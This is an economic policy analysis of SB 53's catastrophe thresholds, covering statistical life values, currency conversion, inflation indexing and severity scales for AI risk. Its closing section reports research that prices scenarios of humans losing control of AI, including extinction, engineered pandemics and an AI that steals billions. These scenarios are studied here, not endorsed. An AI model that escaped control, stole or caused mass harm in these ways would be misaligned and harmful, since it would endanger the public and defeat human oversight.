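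Viscusi and Masterman had a good reason for not relying directly on foreign studies. The average VSL in those studies was $15.6 million, higher than the US average of $13.0 million, even though the workers earned about 30 percent less. Viscusi and Masterman think that researchers abroad used US results to judge which estimates were believable.

Their figures are in 2015 dollars and start from a US VSL of $9.6 million. The third column below scales them to the Department of Transportation's current $14.2 million, assuming incomes relative to the US haven't changed since.

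| Place | VSL in the 2017 article | Scaled to a US VSL of $14.2 million | SB 53's $20 million ÷ scaled VSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi | $45,000 | $66,000 | 300 |
| Average low-income country | $107,000 | $158,000 | 127 |
| Average lower-middle-income country | $420,000 | $619,000 | 32 |
| Colombia | $1.2 million | $1.8 million | 11 |
| United Kingdom | $7.4 million | $10.9 million | 1.8 |
| Australia | $10.3 million | $15.2 million | 1.3 |
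| Bermuda | $18.3 million | $27 million | 0.7 |

The rows for poor countries are the least certain. Of the 13 foreign countries in the data, only India and Pakistan were not high-income, so the figure for Burundi extrapolates well beyond the evidence. The choice of elasticity also greatly affects results for countries with incomes so far from those in the data. The article gives results for four elasticities for an average low-income country, where income was about $620 a year. Dividing each VSL by 1,000 gives roughly what a person would pay to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of death.

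| Elasticity | VSL | Payment to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk | Share of a year's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | $931,000 | $931 | 150 percent |
| 1.0 | $107,000 | $107 | 17 percent |
| 1.10 | $67,000 | $67 | 11 percent |
| 2.0 | $1,000 | $1 | 0.2 percent |

The first row can't be right, because hardly anyone could spend a year and a half's income on removing so small a risk. The last row seems too low, since it values a life at less than two years' income. That leaves an elasticity near 1, where people in poor countries would give up the same share of income as Americans. Surveys also support this. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, found an elasticity of about 0.55 in affluent countries and 1.0 in poorer ones.

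### Why the casualty test is not too generous

At a VSL of $158,000, 50 deaths in a low-income country are valued at $7.9 million, and it takes about 6,300 deaths to match $1 billion. Someone who applied the local VSL mechanically might conclude that a legal threshold of 50 casualties is far too low for a poor country, and that the threshold should be in the thousands.

This is a misunderstanding of what a low VSL measures. People in Burundi would pay less for safety because they have less money and need it for food and medicine. It doesn't follow that they mind dying less. Their VSL helps their own government decide whether to spend their taxes on guardrails or clinics, since a rule that cost them $5 million per life saved would take money they need more urgently for other things. But under SB 53 the developer pays for the assessment, so the victims' ability to pay has no bearing on how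 many of them should count.

The local VSL is a reason to change the dollar test. If people in a low-income country would consider a loss of $7.9 million, spread among themselves, about as bad as 50 deaths, then they would consider a $1 billion loss about as bad as 6,300 deaths. A $900 million loss would fall below the law's threshold even though they would consider it worse than 5,000 deaths. The ratio is so high there because the dollar test is much too hard to meet.

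### The 1995 dispute over unequal values of life

Economists and diplomats argued over the same problem in 1995, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) was preparing its second major report. A chapter on the social costs of climate change expressed deaths and other damage in dollars, and based the value of a life on what people in each region would pay to avoid risks.

The journalist Fred Pearce reported in *Global row over value of human life* (1995) that the values placed on a life ranged from $1.5 million in the richest countries to $100,000 in poorer ones. At a meeting in Geneva that July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and elsewhere vetoed a summary of the work. They wanted one value for everyone, preferably the higher one.

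Months earlier, India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, had called the method "absurd and discriminatory" in a letter to other governments, which appears in the Global Commons Institute's *GCI submission to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Working Group Three* (1995). Nath argued that developing countries had not caused climate change and that victims' incomes should not determine the value of their lives. He also complained that expressing damage in US dollars understated what developing countries would lose, and the same objection applies to SB 53's dollar test.

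The Global Commons Institute, a small London pressure group, supplied much of the detailed criticism. Its co-founder Aubrey Meyer pointed out that the chapter put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2 percent of world output, while preventing the doubling would cost more than 2 percent, so governments could conclude that letting the warming happen was cheaper. Meyer also noticed that when the economists valued future lives in poor countries, they assumed those countries would stay poor, although other IPCC work projected that they would grow richer and emit more.

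Meyer and Cooper (1995), in *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change*, argued that the chapter's economists should ask people harmed by other countries' emissions how much compensation they would accept, not how much they would pay to escape the harm. Income doesn't limit how much compensation a person can ask for.

In reply, David Pearce of University College London, who co-wrote the chapter, presented the dispute as "scientific correctness versus political correctness". He accepted that a common value might be legitimate but said the IPCC hadn't asked for one, and that there was no scientific basis for using the rich-country value everywhere. He also denied that the chapter recommended doing nothing, and told Times Higher Education that critics didn't understand its method. Down To Earth's *Choppy weather at climate meet* reports that Richard Tol, another co-author, said the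 IPCC's job was to review the existing literature. Even so, according to The Independent, the documents included the admission that the values "reflect discrimination against the less well off".

Pearce also argued that averaging the values would hardly change the total. An example shows that this is true and why it didn't satisfy anyone. Suppose climate change kills 10 people in rich countries and 90 in poor ones.

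| Value per life | Total | Poor countries' share |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million in rich countries, $100,000 in poor ones | $24 million | 38 percent |
| The average, $240,000, for everyone | $24 million | 90 percent |
| $1.5 million for everyone | $150 million | 90 percent |

Using the average value leaves the total unchanged but shows that almost all the harm falls on the poor. Using the rich-country value multiplies the total by six. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, which governments eventually approved, made both points in general terms and acknowledged that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives, but the chapter's figures stayed the same.

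Pearce was right that a survey of what people would pay is a factual matter. But when the authors added those payments across countries, they gave a dollar the same importance whether a banker or a subsistence farmer lost it. That was an ethical choice, which they couldn't derive from the studies they were reviewing. In their later reply, *Extensions and alternatives to climate change impact valuation*, Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce (1998) acknowledged that the damage estimates were quite sensitive to such choices.

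SB 53's casualty test values every life equally, so it avoids the part of the dispute that made headlines, but the objection about property still applies to its dollar test. Meyer and Cooper objected that the economists valued a hectare of Chinese wetland at a tenth as much as one in a rich country, and they recalculated the damage step by step. In their central estimates, using rich-country values for lives added about $350 billion a year to the damage in developing countries, and using them for everything else added another $700 billion. Their other assumptions were often pessimistic, so the totals are not very reliable, but the comparison suggests that treating lives equally fixes only part of the problem.

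### Converting currencies by what they buy

The smallest fix is purchasing-power conversion, which replaces the market exchange rate with one based on what money buys locally. If a dollar's worth of kwacha buys about three times as much in Malawi as a dollar buys in the United States, damage worth about $333 million at market rates would count as $1 billion. This would also protect the threshold from sudden devaluations.

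Using purchasing-power rates helps less than it seems to. A loss of $333 million is still nearly 3 percent of Malawi's GDP, more than 800 times the share of US GDP that $1 billion represents. Purchasing-power rates correct for lower prices but not for lower real incomes. They also average prices across everything a country buys, including local services such as haircuts, while the replacement for a wrecked power transformer is imported at the world price.

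The 1995 chapter made the easy mistake of mixing the two kinds of exchange rate. It measured China's climate damage as $16.7 billion in purchasing-power dollars, then divided by a GDP of $356 billion at market rates, which gave a loss of 4.7 percent. China's GDP in purchasing-power dollars was $2,431 billion, so on the chapter's own assumptions the loss should have been 0.7 percent. Meyer and Cooper quote Tol as calling this a "slip" that had survived many reviews.

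### Measuring losses against GDP

A threshold could instead be a share of the affected country's GDP. The UN's Sendai Framework, a 2015 agreement on reducing disaster risk, has a similar target of reducing direct economic losses relative to global GDP by 2030. Expensive buildings in rich countries still dominate the total when losses are divided by global GDP, so removing the bias requires comparing each country's losses with its own GDP.

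No single percentage of GDP works well for countries with economies of very different sizes. SB 53's $1 billion threshold is about 0.003 percent of US GDP. The same share of Malawi's GDP is less than $400,000, and a single warehouse fire could exceed that. A threshold of one percent would be a sensible $120 million in Malawi but would be too high in the United States, at $310 billion.

A legislature could address this by setting the threshold at $1 billion or 1 percent of national GDP, whichever is less. The threshold for the United States would stay at $1 billion, and the rule would cover far more disasters in poor countries. But in Tuvalu, a Pacific state of about 10,000 people, a loss of only around $600,000 would be enough, since that is 1 percent of GDP. The change also wouldn't help a poor region of a rich country, where the threshold would still be $1 billion.

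### Weighting losses by income

Income weighting goes further by counting a poor person's dollar for more. The 2023 version of the White House's Circular A-4 on regulatory analysis allowed agencies to do this for groups within the United States. Its default formula was

weight = (median income ÷ the group's income)^1.4

With income weights, a dollar lost by people with a quarter of the median income would count about seven times as much as a dollar lost by people with the median income. Agencies had little time to use these weights before a 2025 executive order brought back the 2003 circular, which doesn't include them.

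Weighting can change which disasters look worst. In *Unbreakable* (2017), a World Bank study of 117 countries, Stéphane Hallegatte and colleagues estimated that natural disasters destroy $327 billion of assets a year but reduce wellbeing by as much as a $520 billion fall in consumption would. The poorest fifth suffer 11 percent of the asset losses but 47 percent of the wellbeing losses, because they have little to fall back on.

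Weights also fix the mismatch between SB 53's two tests. If the VSL is proportional to income and the weight is inversely proportional to it, every life has the same weighted value. SB 53's ratio would then be about 1.4 times the VSL in Malawi, as it is in the United States. The IPCC's Working Group III made a related point in its third assessment, which described a single average value for all countries as a special case of income weighting. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) later described this as advice to use uniform values.

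The cost is that the exponent decides almost everything when incomes are far apart. GDP per person is about 167 times as high in the United States as in Malawi. These are the losses in Malawi that would match $1 billion in the United States:

| Exponent | Equivalent loss in Malawi |
|---|---|
| 1 | $6 million |
| 1.4 | $770,000 |
| 2 | $36,000 |

Economists defend values across this range, but a legislature could hardly accept a catastrophe threshold as low as the price of a pickup truck. The 2023 circular's formula was meant for differences within one country, where the choice of value matters much less. A developer would also have to guess the incomes of victims it can't identify in advance.

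### Counting people who lose homes or livelihoods

The remaining option is to add a third test that counts people instead of dollars. The Sendai Framework already tracks how many people have homes destroyed or livelihoods disrupted by disasters. Such a count would treat everyone alike, as the casualty test does, and wouldn't need exchange rates, GDP tables or an exponent.

If 2.5 people live in each of the 2,500 houses in the American example, a disaster that costs $1 billion in rebuilding makes 6,250 people homeless. A threshold of about 6,000 people made homeless would therefore be roughly as demanding as the present dollar test for a disaster that destroys American homes. In Malawi, where households are larger, 6,250 people live in about 1,400 houses, which would cost $7 million to rebuild. That is close to the $6 million that income weighting gives with an exponent of 1, but counting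 people doesn't require anyone to defend an exponent.

The dollar test would have to stay, because a theft or a wrecked factory can cost billions without making anyone homeless. A third figure would also create new implied ratios. With a test of 6,250 people, one death or serious injury would correspond to 125 people losing their homes, and critics could reasonably ask what justifies that ratio.

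Livelihoods are harder to count than houses. Many people in poor countries are paid through their phones, so a cyberattack on a payment network could stop millions of them from trading for a few days. Drafters would need to set a minimum duration, such as six months without a main source of income, so that a short outage does not count as a catastrophe.

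## Checking how fixed dollar figures change with inflation and growth

SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws fix their dollar tests at $1 billion with no adjustment for inflation, so the tests become a little easier to meet every year that prices rise. If prices and incomes grow at ordinary rates, the value of a statistical life (VSL) will exceed the $20 million per death that the laws imply in about eight years. After that, the dollar test will be easier to meet than one set at 50 times the VSL.

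### What the laws adjust and review

AGORA's copy of SB 53 has no clause that automatically adjusts its dollar figures for inflation or growth. This applies to the $1 billion test, the $500 million revenue figure that defines a large developer and the $1 million cap on fines. The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315 also have no such clause for their $1 billion tests.

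The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which was vetoed, would have adjusted its $500 million damage figure every year from January 2026, using California's consumer price index and rounding to the nearest $100. At 2.5 percent inflation, the figure would have reached $640 million after ten years. The bill would have made the same adjustment to its $100 million training-cost figure, which helped determine which models it covered. In June 2024, legislative staff had written in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that only future legislation could change the training-cost figure.

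SB 1047 had an inflation clause that Senator Wiener could have reused when he drafted SB 53. He may have left it out on purpose, or it may have been lost when he dropped many other parts of SB 1047.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This review covers the $500 million revenue threshold for large frontier developers, but no official has to review the $1 billion damage threshold in the definition of "catastrophic risk".

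The department can recommend changes, but only the Legislature can adopt them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. An earlier draft gave the Attorney General rulemaking power over the definition of "large developer" but not over the harm figures, according to the July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

New York and Illinois have broader reviews. From 2028, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services must publish a yearly report that can recommend updates to any part of the RAISE Act. The Illinois emergency management agency must publish a similar yearly report from 2029, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists recommended updates to the state's law among the report's contents. New York's office can also make rules, but only to implement the act, so it almost certainly couldn't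 change the $1 billion figure.

Companies can change their own thresholds faster. SB 53 requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. They can change a dollar figure at any time, but if the change is material, they must publish a justification within 30 days.

### When the VSL overtakes the ratio

If prices rise at a yearly rate *i*, then after *t* years

real value of $1 billion = $1 billion ÷ (1 + *i*)^*t*

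At 2.5 percent inflation, $1 billion will buy in ten years what $781 million buys today, and in twenty years what $610 million buys today. Suppose a cyberattack destroys a chemical plant that would cost $800 million to replace, which falls short of SB 53's $1 billion threshold. Ten years later, an identical plant would cost $1.02 billion, so the same attack would meet the threshold. Inflation therefore widens the law's coverage of property damage but not of casualties, because the casualty test stays at "more than 50 people".

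The VSL rises with both prices and real income. If *g* is the yearly growth in real income and *e* is the income elasticity of the VSL, then

VSL after *t* years = VSL today × [(1 + *i*) × (1 + *g*)^*e*]^*t*

With inflation of 2.5 percent, real income growth of 2 percent and an elasticity of 1, the VSL grows by about 4.5 percent a year, since 1.025 × 1.02 = 1.0455. Starting from the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million, it reaches $20 million after

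*t* = ln(20 ÷ 14.2) ÷ ln(1.0455) = 7.7 years

This points to 2033, counting from 2025. The Department of Transportation's own series suggests a slightly later date. Its VSL grew by an average of 3.5 percent a year from 2012 to 2025, and at that rate it would reach $20 million in about 2035. At the average rate since 2020, 4.1 percent, it would reach $20 million in 2034. Growth varied from year to year, from 1.7 percent in 2021 to 5.9 percent in 2022.

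When the VSL reaches $20 million, SB 53's parity figure will be 50 × $20 million = $1 billion, the same as the statute's dollar test. The two tests would then match without the legislature amending the statute, but the parity figure would keep rising. At 4.5 percent growth, the VSL would be about $35 million by 2045 and the parity figure $1.7 billion, so the dollar test would be less than 60 percent of parity.

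A higher VSL doesn't by itself change which events the law covers. A model that could help someone kill 60 people meets the casualty test whether the VSL is $14 million or $35 million. The crossing date only marks when the comparison between the two tests reverses.

That date also assumes that every casualty dies. If half of them die and the rest are seriously injured, SB 53's price per life-equivalent is $36 million, and the VSL takes 21 years to reach it. If only a fifth die, the price is $70 million and the VSL takes 36 years. How injuries are counted therefore affects the date far more than whether the VSL grows at 3.5 or 4.5 percent.

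A change in the government's method could also move the date the VSL reaches $20 million by years. The U.S. Department of Transportation started with a VSL of $2.5 million in 1993, according to its *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008). Inflation alone would have raised that to only about $5.6 million by 2025. Much of the remaining increase came when the department adopted new estimates, first $5.8 million in 2008 and then $9.1 million for 2012. The VSL needs to rise by only 41 percent to reach $20 million, so another revision on that scale could take it there almost at once. A downward revision could delay the date by just as long.

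### How AI could change the dates

AI has so far done little to bring the crossing closer. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centers has raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent. The effect is small because most of the equipment is imported. Including the accompanying stock market boom raises the estimate to 0.6 percent. Even if all of that became higher income for ordinary people, it would add only $85,000 to the VSL and bring the crossing forward by about seven weeks.

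These estimates cover extra spending, not what workers can produce with AI. Furman considers the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find small effects on productivity so far, and they think the recent pickup in productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

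In July 2026, Furman predicted that yearly growth in labor productivity could rise from 1.5 percent to about 2.5 percent, but not to the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley imagine (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Furman is optimistic partly because companies use only a small part of what existing models can do.

The table uses 2.5 percent inflation and assumes that real incomes grow as fast as productivity. The last column uses an elasticity of 0.5, which is closer to estimates from wage studies within the United States.

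| Case | Real income growth | VSL growth, elasticity 1 | Years to $20 million, elasticity 1 | Years to $20 million, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman's starting point | 1.5% | 4.0% | 8.7 | 10.7 |
| Ordinary growth | 2% | 4.6% | 7.7 | 9.9 |
| Furman's forecast | 2.5% | 5.1% | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Fast-growth scenario | 10% | 12.8% | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Very fast-growth scenario | 20% | 23% | 1.7 | 3.0 |

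Furman's forecast brings the crossing forward by less than two years. The last two rows are scenarios rather than forecasts. They show what would happen if AI transformed the whole economy, with time measured from when the faster growth begins. In the last scenario, the VSL passes $20 million in under two years, so a legislature that reviewed the figures every five years would miss the crossing.

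A dramatic boom in one industry isn't enough to produce those scenarios. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, work backwards from the large technology companies' investment plans, which make financial sense only if profits grow enough to pay for them. The size of those plans implies a boom that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. If that sector made up 5 percent of the economy, a standard approximation puts the direct effect on total output at

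0.05 × ln(2.7) = about 5 percent

A one-time 5 percent increase in everyone's income would make the crossing happen only about a year earlier. The effect would be larger if cheap AI then raised productivity in other industries, or if the AI sector became a much larger share of the economy.

Output could also grow much faster than the VSL. US estimates of the VSL come mostly from the extra pay workers require to accept dangerous jobs. That extra pay might not rise much if most of the gains from AI went to shareholders, or if AI pushed down pay in many jobs. Projections based on GDP growth would then put the crossing too early.

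### More valuable property and cheaper software

Growth from AI also affects how much damage a disaster causes in dollars, most clearly in the case of data centers. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) describes a projection by economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or an average of 3.63 percent of US GDP a year. SB 53's $1 billion threshold is about a hundredth of 1 percent of that total. An attack on a site with $40 billion of buildings and equipment would meet the dollar test if it destroyed slightly more than 2.5 percent of their value.

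SB 53 requires the damage to come from a single incident, so the effect of new property depends on whether one incident could damage much of it. If ten separate $300 million warehouses are built, a fire in one of them still isn't a catastrophe under the law, but one cyberattack could wreck all ten if they run the same control software.

AI could also make some property cheaper to replace. Suppose an attack erases software that would cost $1.2 billion to rewrite. If AI cuts that cost by 90 percent, the loss may be only $120 million, and the same attack would no longer meet the dollar test. Physical equipment may not get cheaper. Carollo and colleagues find that prices have risen for goods that data centers need, such as memory chips, so destroying the same goods now causes a larger dollar loss.

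| Effect of AI-driven growth | Events that meet the $1 billion test | Implied ratio ÷ VSL |
|---|---|---|
| More valuable property in one place or on one system | More | No change |
| Higher incomes and a higher VSL | No change | Falls |
| Cheaper replacement of what AI produces | Fewer | No direct change |

On balance, these changes probably make the law cover more incidents, because factories, power grids and data centers are worth far more than the software that AI can cheaply rewrite. But if a company's main assets are code and data, its possible losses could shrink while the economy booms.

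Falling consumer prices would also complicate any inflation clause. If AI lowered prices by 5 percent a year while real incomes grew by 20 percent, the VSL would rise by 14 percent a year in dollars, assuming an elasticity of 1 (0.95 × 1.20 = 1.14). A clause that followed consumer prices in both directions would lower the dollar test by 5 percent a year, so the gap between the VSL and the test would widen faster than if the test had stayed at $1 billion.

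### What happened to other fixed sums

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. The Treasury set that figure in 1972, when $10,000 bought roughly what $77,000 buys now, and has not changed it since. Inflation turned a rule about very large amounts of cash into one that applies to someone buying a used car. Banks now file around 20 million of these reports a year.

Inflation would add less of a burden under SB 53's $1 billion threshold than under the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions. Each additional cash transaction above $10,000 requires another form. Under SB 53, a developer assesses a few broad dangers, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure, rather than filing a separate report for each possible disaster above $1 billion. Most of these dangers could already cause more than $1 billion of damage, so inflation would bring few new ones over the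 threshold.

Gas pipeline operators must report incidents that kill someone, put someone in hospital or cause property damage above a set amount. That amount stayed at $50,000 from 1984 until 2021, when the federal pipeline safety agency raised it to $122,000 to make up for inflation and began adjusting it every year. By July 2025 it was $149,700. A single death still requires a report, so indexation changes only the property threshold, as it would in SB 53.

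The same agency's fines show how indexation can fail. Federal law requires agencies to adjust their maximum civil penalties each year using the consumer price index for the previous October. The 2025 government shutdown prevented officials from producing that October's figure, and the law provides no substitute. Stars Hazmat's *PHMSA Civil Penalty Amounts Will Not Increase for 2026* (2026) explains that the agency therefore kept its 2025 amounts. SB 1047's inflation clause had the same weakness because it specified one index and no alternative.

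The Defense Department has instead updated its accident classes manually. It raised the dollar threshold for the most serious class in 1989, 2009 and 2019, and over the long run these increases slightly exceeded inflation. Between increases, however, the threshold lost much of its value. The $1 million set in 1989 was worth about 42 percent less by 2009, so repairs that would once have put an accident in the second class were enough to put it in the most serious one.

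### Whether to index the dollar test

The best argument against indexation is that the figures are too rough for it to matter much. A developer that foresees a cyberattack on a power grid can't tell whether the damage would be $1 billion or $1.28 billion, the difference made by ten years of 2.5 percent inflation. A fixed $1 billion is also easy to remember and quote, and developers can use the same number in several states. If California and New York each used a regional price index, their definitions of a catastrophe would soon differ slightly for no good reason.

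Legislators also make much larger changes than inflation does. New York's amendments reduced its maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. At 2.5 percent inflation, a fixed fine would take 93 years to lose that much of its value. California halved its casualty test in a single set of committee amendments. While lawmakers are revising a law, inflation has little time to distort it, and they can reconsider the casualty and dollar tests together, whereas indexing would adjust only the dollar figure.

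The difficulty is that lawmakers lose interest, as the cash-reporting rule shows. An index works even when nobody is paying attention. But an index of consumer prices would only slow the drift in SB 53's ratio, because the VSL also rises with real income. These are the results with 2.5 percent inflation, 2 percent real income growth and an elasticity of 1:

| Rule for the dollar test | Dollar test after ten years | Years until the VSL overtakes the ratio |
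|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $1 billion | $1 billion | 7.7 |
| Indexed to consumer prices | $1.28 billion | 17.3 |
| Indexed to the VSL | $1.56 billion | Never |

Indexing to the VSL would permanently fix the ratio at 1.4 times the VSL. That makes sense only if the legislature thinks 1.4 is the right multiple, and there is no sign in the record that anyone in California chose it. Indexing would also tie a state law to a federal figure that can change sharply when an agency changes its method.

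Some people will welcome the drift because they think the law covers too little and already consider $1 billion too high. Inflation lowers the threshold in real terms each year without the Legislature having to amend the law. According to SB 53's findings, smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and the state may then need more legislation.

Inflation is a poor way to widen the law, though. It extends coverage to smaller property losses but not to smaller numbers of casualties, and most supporters care mainly about risks to people. It also reduces the real value of SB 53's maximum penalty, from $1 million to $781,000 after ten years at 2.5 percent. Supporters who want broader coverage would do better to ask for a lower casualty threshold and a fine indexed to inflation.

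A yearly review seems better than automatic indexation while AI laws are changing so quickly. California could add "catastrophic risk" to the definitions its Department of Technology already has to review, and ask the department to report the current parity figure. That would take one multiplication a year, and it would still work if AI made incomes grow at a rate no drafter expected in 2025. If the Legislature later stopped revising the law, it could add an inflation clause like SB 1047's, with a backup index in case the first is missing.

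## Putting deaths and dollars on one scale

Like the refinery fire, an attack that kills 40 people and destroys $800 million of property meets neither of SB 53's tests. The law could cover such events by adding together the fraction of each threshold that an event reaches. It would then apply the exchange rate of $20 million per casualty that its thresholds now only imply. Some AI risk researchers already convert deaths into dollars, at values from $50,000 to $10 million per death.

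### An additive rule

Under an additive rule, a harm would count as catastrophic if

casualties ÷ 50 + damage ÷ $1 billion ≥ 1

For the attack above, this gives

40 ÷ 50 + $800 million ÷ $1 billion = 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6

The additive rule would cover everything that SB 53 covers now, because those events have at least one share of 1 or more. It would also cover mixed events, such as 25 casualties with $500 million of damage. On a graph with one share on each axis, SB 53 leaves out a square, and the additive rule would leave out only the triangular half nearest zero.

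One objection to a combined scale is that legislators would have to defend a dollar value for each casualty. An event with 45 casualties would need $100 million of damage to qualify, and an event with 44 would need $120 million, so someone would ask why one casualty is worth $20 million. Legislators would have a good answer even if $20 million were the wrong figure. The table compares the attack with two events at the edge of SB 53's definition, treating every casualty as a death.

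| Price per death | Total for 40 deaths and $800 million | Worse than $1 billion of damage alone? | Worse than 50 deaths alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.6 million (UK Treasury) | $904 million | No | Yes |
| $6.6 million (HHS low) | $1.06 billion | Yes | Yes |
| $14.2 million (Transportation) | $1.37 billion | Yes | Yes |
| $21.5 million (HHS high) | $1.66 billion | Yes | Yes |
| $100 million (OpenAI's most likely ratio) | $4.8 billion | Yes | No |

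The attack is worse than both edge events at any price between $5 million and $80 million, and worse than at least one of them at any price at all. This holds for every event whose shares add up to 1 or more. Let *A* be how bad 50 deaths are and *B* how bad $1 billion of damage is, and let *x* and *y* be the event's two shares. Then

total harm = *xA* + *yB* ≥ (*x* + *y*) × the smaller of *A* and *B*

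If *x* + *y* is at least 1, the event is at least as bad as one that just meets the current definition. A legislator can therefore support the additive rule without knowing what a life is worth in dollars. The argument assumes that each extra death adds the same amount of harm as the last, and that the same is true of each extra dollar of damage.

The additive rule is harder to evade by understating expected harm. Suppose a developer honestly expects 55 casualties and $800 million of damage. Under SB 53, lowering the casualty estimate by 10 percent would take the event outside the definition. Under the additive rule, the same change would lower the event's score from 1.9 to 1.79, still well above the threshold of 1. But the additive rule could also make smaller disputes matter. With 45 casualties, a dispute over whether $100 million of lost profits counts as property could decide the result,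 while under SB 53 it would be irrelevant unless the damage was already close to $1 billion.

The existing rule is clearer, because a journalist can check it without a calculator. The additive rule would also broaden the law, and opponents of the law would notice. Raising the required total to 1.5 would offset some of the broadening, but an attack that killed 60 people and caused no damage would no longer qualify.

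The choice would probably matter little for a developer's planning. A model that could help cause 40 deaths and $800 million of damage could usually help cause 60 deaths as well, so the developer would have to assess the risk under either rule. The choice would matter more after a disaster, when investigators have real figures.

### A scale at $10 million per death

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) contains the clearest conversion between deaths and dollars in AI risk research. It adapts a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to combine the likelihood of an accident with its severity. Assessors give each scenario a severity level from 1 to 6, and each level has a minimum number of deaths and a minimum amount of damage.

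The death figures come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. The minimum for level 2 is 21 deaths, rounded to 20. The minimum for level 3 is 21 × 34 = 714, rounded to 700, and for level 4 it is 714 × 55 = 39,270, rounded to 40,000. Wisakanto and colleagues then converted the deaths into equivalent amounts of other harms.

| Level | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death |
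|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 2, tragic | 20 | $200 million | $10 million |
| 3, severe | 700 | $7 billion | $10 million |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $10 million |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | $800,000 |

The exchange rate is $10 million per death at four of the six levels, so it is clearly deliberate. It falls to $1 million at level 4 and to less than $1 million at level 6.

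The Level 4 dollar figure is almost certainly missing a zero. At $10 million per death, 40,000 deaths come to $400 billion, not $40 billion. The death count is consistent with the table's figures for people who lose their jobs for a year or more. Each of the first four levels has about 300 such job losses per death, and Level 4 has 12 million, which is exactly 300 × 40,000.

The jobs column contains an obvious error, which makes a second error more plausible. Level 5 lists 15,000 unemployed, fewer than level 3, but a ratio of 300 unemployed per death would give about 1 billion. Elsewhere, the paper gives an example of a level 4 harm with losses equivalent to $500 billion, which is consistent with a minimum of either $400 billion or $40 billion.

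The missing zero would change some results. A $100 billion loss with no deaths is level 4 on the printed table and would be level 3 on a corrected one. If its probability is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, its risk score is 4 instead of 2, on a scale from 0 to 9. The summary report uses the highest score in each group of scenarios, so averaging wouldn't hide the difference.

Using $10 million per life instead of the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million matters much less. The death thresholds for adjacent levels differ by a factor of at least 20, so a 42 percent change in the value per life would change the level of only those events already close to a boundary.

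### The limit set by world wealth

The price at level 6 is probably low for a different reason, which is that the dollar loss can't exceed the world's total wealth. At $10 million each, 500 million deaths come to $5,000 trillion, but total world wealth is about $487 trillion, according to UBS figures that Stix and colleagues use. The $400 trillion in the table is about 80 percent of that wealth.

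This limit can't explain level 4, because $400 billion is less than a thousandth of world wealth. It might explain level 6, but that is only a guess, since the paper's description of how the scale was built doesn't mention a cap.

On any scale that matches deaths with property damage, some death tolls are too high for any amount of damage to match, because the damage can't exceed the world's total wealth. At $10 million per death, that wealth is equivalent to about 49 million deaths, or 0.6 percent of the world's population. At $14.2 million, it is equivalent to about 34 million.

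Counting lost income as well as property raises the limit but does not remove it. World output is about $111 trillion a year. If all of it stopped forever, the loss would be worth about $3,700 trillion today, assuming output would otherwise have stayed constant and a 3 percent discount rate. At $10 million per death, that equals 370 million deaths, still fewer than the 500 million at level 6.

A scale that goes this high can either lower the dollar value per death or leave the dollar column blank. Lowering the value oddly makes each death at level 6 count for less than a twelfth as much as a death at level 5. Leaving the column blank seems better, especially since the value of a statistical life (VSL) is a poor guide to risks that threaten a large share of the population.

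### Scenarios converted into dollars

Stix and colleagues ran into the same limit when they compared stories about humans losing control of AI. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 such scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They used that cost to represent both how severe each scenario was and how hard it would be to stop.

Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction. The report puts the cost of extinction at $543.5 trillion, the average of world wealth ($487 trillion) and a $600 trillion estimate from a 2004 book by the judge Richard Posner, who valued each life at $50,000. Posner's estimate implies a population of 12 billion. With the population of about 8 billion that the report uses elsewhere, it would be $400 trillion.

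Posner's figure of $50,000 per life is less than 1/280 of the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life (VSL). A scale that values all 8 billion people at no more than the world's total wealth of $487 trillion could not go much higher, because that wealth comes to about $61,000 per person.

The other scenarios rely on quite different kinds of cost:

- For a pandemic that kills between 2 billion and 2.8 billion people, the estimate is $100 trillion to $140 trillion, which counts only the deaths, at $50,000 each.
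- For a pandemic that throws the world "into chaos", it is $14.4 trillion, based on what COVID-19 cost the world economy.
- For an AI email assistant that makes people anxious and distrustful, it is $6.3 billion a year, which is the cost of treating 2.74 million more American adults for anxiety.
- For an AI that steals billions of dollars, it is $3 billion, a cautious guess at the amount stolen.

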